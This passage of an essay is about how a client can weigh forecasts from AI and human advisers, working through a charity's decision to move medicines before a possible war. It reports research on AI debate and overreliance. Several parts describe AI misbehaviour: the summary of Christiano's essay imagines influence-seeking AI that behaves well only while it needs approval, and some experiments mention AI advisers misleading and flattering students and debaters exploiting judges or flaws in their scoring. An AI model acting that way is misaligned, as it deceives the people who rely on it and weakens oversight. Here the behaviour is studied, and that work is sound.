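| 10% of the time | 90% |
| 50% of the time | 82% |
| Always | 80% |

If advisers even occasionally share a judgment, their unanimous agreement loses most of its value as evidence. Ten advisers judging independently would seldom all agree, so when ten advisers do agree, they probably share a judgment.

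Asking one model ten times is close to the last row. Metaculus's own bots forecast each question five times and combine the answers, which smooths out random variation. Combining answers can't correct a misunderstanding, because the model brings the same one to all five. Giving each copy a different role, such as an economist or a general, changes the arguments more than the knowledge behind them.

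Forecasting systems from different companies are often more similar than they seem. Metaculus surveyed the makers of bots in its spring contest. The ten best-placed outside developers who replied all used a recent version of GPT-5 in their final forecasts, and nine of them used GPT-5.4. Many systems also follow the same market prices. Dominus found 77 sets of forecasts on ForecastBench that had a correlation above 0.95 with the market. If two such systems agree, the client may just be getting the market's forecast twice. Human forecasts may not be an independent check either, since some superforecasters wrote that they had used the market price too.

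Adding more bots has not helped. In the summer contest, the ten best bots scored −0.26 against the professionals, but a team of all 274 scored −12.08. Metaculus had seen the same pattern in the spring and attributed it to the lower skill of the extra bots. That is probably part of the reason, but random mistakes would tend to cancel out in so large a group, so the weaker bots probably made many of the same mistakes.

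Some developers look for models that make different mistakes. The maker of the best open-source bot in the spring contest included xAI's Grok because its forecasts were less correlated with the other models' forecasts. A client can check whether systems make different mistakes by comparing their errors on questions that have already resolved. But those questions mostly had horizons of weeks or months, and two systems that make different mistakes about next month's inflation could still produce forecasts for the next twenty years that rest on the same wrong assumption.

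## Deciding how far to trust advice that cannot be checked in time

A client who has to act this year can't find out in time whether her adviser is a good long-range forecaster, but she can work out how much she would have to trust the advice for it to change her decision. Very little trust may be enough, though some advice wouldn't change her decision even if she trusted it completely.

### How much trust the decision needs

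Suppose a charity runs clinics in a country at peace and keeps its medicines in the capital. An adviser says there is a 40% chance of civil war within five years. War broke out in only 10% of comparable five-year periods elsewhere. Moving the medicines across the border would cost $1 million, and a war would destroy $8 million worth of them if they were still in the capital. (The example and its numbers are invented.)

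Moving is worthwhile if the probability of war times $8 million is more than $1 million, so the threshold is 12.5%. The base rate is below the threshold and the adviser's forecast is far above it, so the charity's director has to decide how to combine the two.

One method is to average them in log-odds. The odds of an event with probability p are p/(1 − p), and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of that. If w is the weight on the adviser, from 0 to 1, then

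combined log-odds = (1 − w) × log-odds of the base rate + w × log-odds of the adviser's forecast

The log-odds are −2.20 for the base rate, −0.41 for the adviser's forecast and −1.95 for the threshold. The combined forecast reaches the threshold when the adviser's forecast has a weight of (2.20 − 1.95)/(2.20 − 0.41), or about 0.14.

| Weight on the adviser | Combined probability of war | Expected gain from moving |
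|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | −$200,000 |
| 0.14 | 12.5% | $0 |
| 0.3 | 16% | $280,000 |
| 0.5 | 21% | $710,000 |
| 1 | 40% | $2,200,000 |

The director should move the medicines whether the adviser deserves a weight of 0.3 or 0.5, so she only has to judge whether the adviser deserves more than 0.14. That is a low bar, since it means raising the odds of war from 1 in 9 to 1 in 7. By Bayes' theorem, an adviser would clear it if she gave warnings like this one about 46% of countries heading for war and 35% of countries that stayed at peace.

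The answer depends on the cost of moving. If moving cost $3 million, the threshold would be 37.5% and the required weight 0.94, so the director would have to trust the adviser almost completely. If it cost $700,000, the base rate alone would justify moving, and she would not need the adviser.

The base rate deserves as much scrutiny as the adviser. If a better set of comparable countries gave 5% instead of 10%, the required weight would rise from 0.14 to 0.39. The required weight also depends on the averaging method. With the 10% base rate, a plain average of the two probabilities would require a weight of only 0.08, so averaging log-odds is more cautious here.

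The director should also choose a weight before she hears the forecast. Otherwise the adviser can get her way by exaggerating. If the adviser said 90% instead of 40%, a weight of 0.06 would be enough to justify moving the medicines. The director should base the weight on other evidence, such as the adviser's record on similar questions and the quality of her reasons.

### Checking the reasons

Suppose the adviser says that the army has gone unpaid since spring, that two generals have broken with the president, and that war followed in 40% of similar past cases. The director can check the soldiers' pay with a few telephone calls, ask diplomats about the generals, and get a list of the past cases. She should also ask what the adviser would forecast if any one of these claims were false. If the forecast would be 11% with the soldiers paid, the telephone calls could settle the matter, because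 11% is below the threshold even if she trusts the adviser completely.

*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) uses two error rates to analyse step-by-step checks of an AI system's claims: how often a check passes a false claim, and how often the person carries out the check incorrectly. If these are 20% and 5%, a false claim gets through at most 25% of the time. Two independent checks would reduce that limit to about 6%, but two calls to the same ministry are not independent enough to achieve this.

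Even if the premises are true, the 40% figure could be wrong, but a statistician can examine the method behind it without waiting five years. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor found major flaws in the methods used in research on predicting civil wars, according to the Carnegie Endowment.

The way an adviser explains a forecast is also weak evidence of its accuracy. *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations* (Karvetski, Huang and colleagues, 2026) studied 55,463 explanations that forecasters had written for the Good Judgment Project. A language model scored each one for sixty patterns, such as using comparable past cases or oversimplifying. The combined score correlated at 0.19 with the accuracy of a single forecast and at 0.51 with a forecaster's accuracy over a season. It was better at identifying weak forecasters than the best ones. A forecaster's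 accuracy in the previous year was a better guide than the score.

People were worse than the model at judging the explanations. On the forecasts both had rated, human ratings correlated with accuracy at 0.07, compared with 0.23 for the model's scores. The human raters strongly favoured long explanations, although length was almost unrelated to accuracy.

These were real geopolitical questions, so the results are more relevant to political advice than most. But the questions were short-range, and the forecasters didn't know about the sixty patterns. An adviser who knew them, especially an AI system, could easily imitate good reasoning. A client can use such scores to reject a badly argued forecast, but should give only a little extra weight to a well-argued one.

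### Paying someone to attack the advice

The director could also hire a second adviser to find mistakes in the first one's case. AI researchers study a version of this called *debate*, in which two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a less knowledgeable judge picks one. They hope that a false claim is harder to defend than to expose. They usually compare debate with *consultancy*, in which a single AI adviser argues for an answer that is wrong about half the time.

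Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, asked 68 people with either mainstream or sceptical views about COVID-19 to judge whether claims about the disease were true. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, used little-known facts about science and technology. The table shows how often people chose the correct answer out of two.

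| Experiment | Before debate | After debate | Before a single adviser | After a single adviser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and colleagues | 63.2% | 70.1% | 61.4% | 60.0% |
| Carro and colleagues | 41.3% | 57.6% | 51.3% | 48.8% |

Debate helped in both experiments, but a single adviser didn't. Some of the worst results came when a single adviser argued for the wrong answer to someone who had started with the right one. In the COVID-19 experiment, only 49% of judgments in such cases were still right afterwards.

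Even after debate, the judges were far from reliable. In the COVID-19 experiment, their confidence in their answers had a Brier score of 0.231, barely better than the 0.25 for saying 50% every time. Judges who had heard a single adviser scored worse, at 0.335. The percentages that Carro and colleagues report imply that about 92 people judged a debate, so 57.6% accuracy is not clearly better than guessing. They had also started well below 50%, and some of them would have improved just by guessing again. Combining several judges' votes, weighted by confidence, did better and raised accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%, while discussion among the judges added nothing.

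Style can also sway a judge. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026), 369 people read AI debates about who had committed the crime in a detective story. The researchers gave one side jargon, extra length, faulty logic or repeated appeals to its opening facts, which moved verdicts towards that side by 8.6 percentage points on average, whether or not it accused the real culprit. They had kept only manipulations that swayed at least one AI judge, so ordinary rhetoric may have less effect.

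A full debate may also be unnecessary. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested AI judges on programming and logic problems. Adding a critic improved the judge's score by 7 to 16 points in three of five pairings of models and made no difference in the other two. A single critique gave most of the benefit, and further rebuttals added nothing measurable. The critic helped when it was better than the judge at recognising wrong answers and the judge checked the critic's objections instead of just summarising them. In Carro and colleagues' tests with AI judges, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85% to 79%, a drop that could be due to chance.

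As with political questions, people held strong opinions about the COVID-19 claims before the debate began. But all these questions already had answers, which the researchers needed to score the judges, whereas nobody knows yet whether the charity's host country will have a war. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025) used subjective questions, but only with AI judges.

A critic can still tell the director that the soldiers were paid last month, or that the adviser left out ten countries where nothing happened. The critic and the adviser should argue about whether the risk of war is above 12.5%. If they argued about whether war will come, the director might conclude that the chances were about even, which would be high enough to justify moving the medicines, even if both sides had argued badly.

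### Advisers trained on what is easy to measure

Using an AI critic to check an AI adviser is less useful if developers have trained both to be convincing rather than right. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano gives a general reason to expect this in *What failure looks like* (2019), where he compares persuading Bob to vote for Alice with helping Bob decide whether he should. A persuader can try many messages and keep the ones that work. Nobody can use trial and error this way to find out whether Alice would help create the society Bob wants, because the answer comes too late and is too hard to measure.

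Christiano expects machine learning to widen the gap between the two tasks, because it is a very powerful form of trial and error. Companies and governments will train systems on measurable substitutes for what they want, such as reported crime for actual crime, or a voter's satisfaction for her welfare. At first the substitutes will mostly work, and people will correct them when they go wrong. But as the systems become harder to understand, people will need other systems to make the corrections, and will judge those by measurable results too. Society could gradually lose the ability to pursue its long-run aims without there ever being a moment when everyone agrees that something has gone wrong.

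The second half of the essay describes a different danger, that some AI systems might come to seek influence for its own sake. They would do well in training and give sensible policy advice because doing so would get them consulted more widely. A good record would then be weak evidence of how such a system would behave once it no longer needed approval.

Carl Shulman objected that the slow decline would be unstable, because people who had fairly trustworthy AI would use it to build better AI and undo the damage. Christiano agreed that people would most likely avoid catastrophe, and said the essay was about what happens if they don't. Wei Dai worried that readers would mistake one vivid story for the whole risk, and listed other risks, such as AI propaganda that drives people mad.

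People also tend to notice when a new tool pursues the wrong goal, but this objection is weakest for the kind of advice that is hardest to test. The mathematician George Dantzig once used his method for solving optimisation problems to plan his own diet, and the first answer included 500 gallons of vinegar. He saw the mistake before following the plan, dropped vinegar from the list and tried again. A government that follows bad advice on a constitution may not see the mistake for twenty years.

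Recent experiments support the first step of Christiano's argument, that advice can win approval without being accurate. Karvetski's evidence suggests that a developer who trained a system on human ratings of its explanations would teach it to write longer ones. *Confirmation bias* (2025) cites experiments in which judges agreed more often with stronger AI consultants and became less accurate as a result. This evidence does not show that whole societies will lose control of their future.

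For questions that resolve quickly, developers can also train systems on whether their forecasts came true, which removes the incentive to flatter. Debate might help with slower questions. Carro and colleagues cite one experiment in which training through debate made a system less likely to exploit flaws in its scoring, and another in which the debaters learned to exploit the judge.

### If hardly anyone can predict it

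Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that better training would help much, because they think many social outcomes are barely predictable by anyone. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, they mention their earlier list of about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about people by predicting their behavior, such as whether they will commit a crime or mistreat a child. Prospect reports that they expect AI to remain bad at predicting rare and surprising events such as revolutions. In a passage quoted on their newsletter, AI Snake Oil, they also predict that AI will not forecast elections and other geopolitical events meaningfully better than trained people.

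That prediction has held so far, though AI systems have roughly caught up with the best human forecasters on short-range questions. *Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset* (2026) also supports the broader view. It tried to predict hundreds of outcomes in people's lives from many years of detailed survey data. The predictions were often poor, and machine learning did little better than a simple method.

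An outcome that can't be predicted with today's data may still be predictable. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) argues this about the Fragile Families Challenge, a competition to predict six outcomes for children and their families, in which every model scored badly. It says that predictions from the data usually available will probably be poor, but that some life outcomes seem much more predictable than others and larger datasets might help. Predicting one person's life also differs from predicting what a state will do. Nuclear specialists, for example, gave useful forecasts 25 years ahead.

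Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* reports that professional forecasters had a Brier score about 0.13 better than guessing on mostly geopolitical questions at Metaculus, while prediction markets on sports beat guessing by only 0.04. Guessing here seems to mean answering 50% to every question, so the 0.13 figure shows that world events are not pure chance, but not how much better the professionals did than they would have by using base rates alone.

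The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes Narayanan and Kapoor's broader claims that advanced AI will spread slowly and that there are strict limits on how fast it can progress. If it is right, forecasting results from 2026 may be a poor guide to the systems of 2030, though even a much better forecaster can't use evidence that doesn't exist yet.

For the charity's director, the disagreement is about how much weight to give the adviser. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right about civil wars, the weight should be near zero and the medicines should stay in the capital. Suppose the director thinks there is an even chance that they are right and an even chance that the weight should be 0.3. Her estimate is then the average of 10% and 16%, or 13%, which is just enough to justify moving the medicines. A client can therefore take this scepticism seriously and still act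 on the advice if doing so costs little enough.

### How people actually weigh AI advice

Psychologists measure a similar weight in experiments. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) defines this "weight of advice" as how far a person shifts her estimate towards the adviser's. A director who raises her estimate from 10% to 16% after an adviser says 40% has moved a fifth of the way. The right amount depends on the adviser, and people are poor at telling good advisers from bad ones unless someone shows them the answers.

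In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) gave students questions about physics, probability and logic, then had them discuss five of them with an AI adviser. In the first four conversations, the adviser always argued for the right answer with some students and always for the wrong answer with others. In one experiment, the fifth conversation was about a question the student had answered correctly and with great confidence, and the adviser always argued for the wrong answer. The table shows how often it persuaded the student.

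| | Adviser right four times | Adviser wrong four times |
|---|---|---|
| Students saw the correct answer after each conversation | 67% | 21% |
| Students never saw the correct answers | 38% | 48% |

Students who saw the answers learned to distrust the bad adviser, though a fifth of them still gave up a correct answer because of its advice. Students who did not see the answers followed the bad adviser at least as often as the good one (48% versus 38%, a difference that could easily be chance). Trust started high and fell only when students saw evidence of mistakes. A client may therefore already trust an AI adviser while she thinks she is waiting for it to earn her trust.

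In another experiment without feedback, students did say that the consistently wrong adviser was wrong more often than the good one. But on the last question, which they were unsure about, 89% sided with the wrong adviser, compared with 90% for the good one. Flattery was the tactic most closely linked to success. In a further experiment, students followed AI advisers 83% of the time and human ones 65%.

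The students had only five short conversations, and the researchers had told the AI to mislead them. Political clients have more time and more at stake, but as Jones and colleagues point out, feedback on political matters may never come.

People can also distrust good advice. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), an AI adviser was right 75% of the time. Participants rejected its advice about 28% of the time when it was right and 39% of the time when it was wrong. They therefore chose correctly at most 64% of the time, when they could have reached 75% by always following the advice. The way the researchers presented the advice affected how often people followed it, but not how well they told good advice from bad.

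Trusting an adviser is also different from acting on its advice. Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, had people discuss a donation with an AI chatbot, another person or nobody. Participants rated the chatbot as more rational, trustworthy and sycophantic than the human adviser, but their donations did not differ. A client's trust is therefore a poor guide to how good the adviser is, and possibly to how much she is relying on it. If she writes down in advance how much weight to give the advice, she can compare that with what she does.

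### Choices that need less trust

The director may have options besides moving the medicines and leaving them where they are. Suppose she can spend $100,000 to reserve a warehouse across the border and then wait. If war comes, there is a 60% chance that she will see it coming in time to move everything for $1 million. If the country stays at peace, there is a 10% chance that a false alarm will lead her to move everything unnecessarily. The table shows the expected cost of each option.

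| Probability of war | Leave the medicines | Move them now | Reserve a warehouse |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $800,000 | $1,000,000 | $570,000 |
| 16% | $1,280,000 | $1,000,000 | $792,000 |
| 40% | $3,200,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,680,000 |

Reserving the warehouse is the cheapest option when the risk of war is between about 5% and 22%. The director should now move immediately only if the adviser deserves a weight above about 0.51. She should reserve it whether the right weight is 0.1 or 0.3, so she no longer has to decide between those two.

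The benefit of reserving depends on getting a warning in time. If the chance of that were 20% instead of 60%, reserving would never be the cheapest option. The director now relies partly on a short-range forecast instead of a five-year one, which is better because she can test short-range forecasters.

Large political decisions are harder to undo. A country can't try out a war, and a reform may strengthen the people who would have to repeal it. Marta's client could still ask parliament to make the rule giving the largest party extra seats expire after two elections. Renewing it should require votes from the opposition, because the party that gained from the rule might otherwise renew it alone. This would limit the harm if Marta is right, without ruling out the reform if she is wrong. It wouldn't help if the governing party took control of the courts before the rule expired.

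A trial is another way to act without fully trusting the adviser. The government could introduce the bonus in half of its town councils, chosen at random. One round of local elections would show how often a party wins two-thirds of the seats with a minority of the vote, but not what a national government would do to the constitutional court. Before the trial, the government should write down which results would lead it to extend the reform or stop.

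Whatever the client chooses, she should keep a dated record of the forecast, the base rate, the weight, the threshold and the options she rejected. If the charity moves its medicines at an estimated risk of 16% and five peaceful years follow, the move will look like a waste of $1 million. The record will show that peace was the most likely result and that moving was still reasonable given what the director knew.

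Somebody also has to review the record after the client leaves office. Her successor may want to blame her or take credit for her work, so an independent body such as a national audit office is better placed to do it. The office could set review dates when the decision is made, perhaps after five, ten and twenty years. It could also pool records from many clients. Suppose 200 unrelated decisions each rested on a forecast of 16% where the base rate was 10%. About 32 of the events should happen if the forecasts were right, and about 20 if the base rate was right. Either total would usually vary by about five through chance, so the office would have a fair chance of telling whether clients had given their advisers too much weight.
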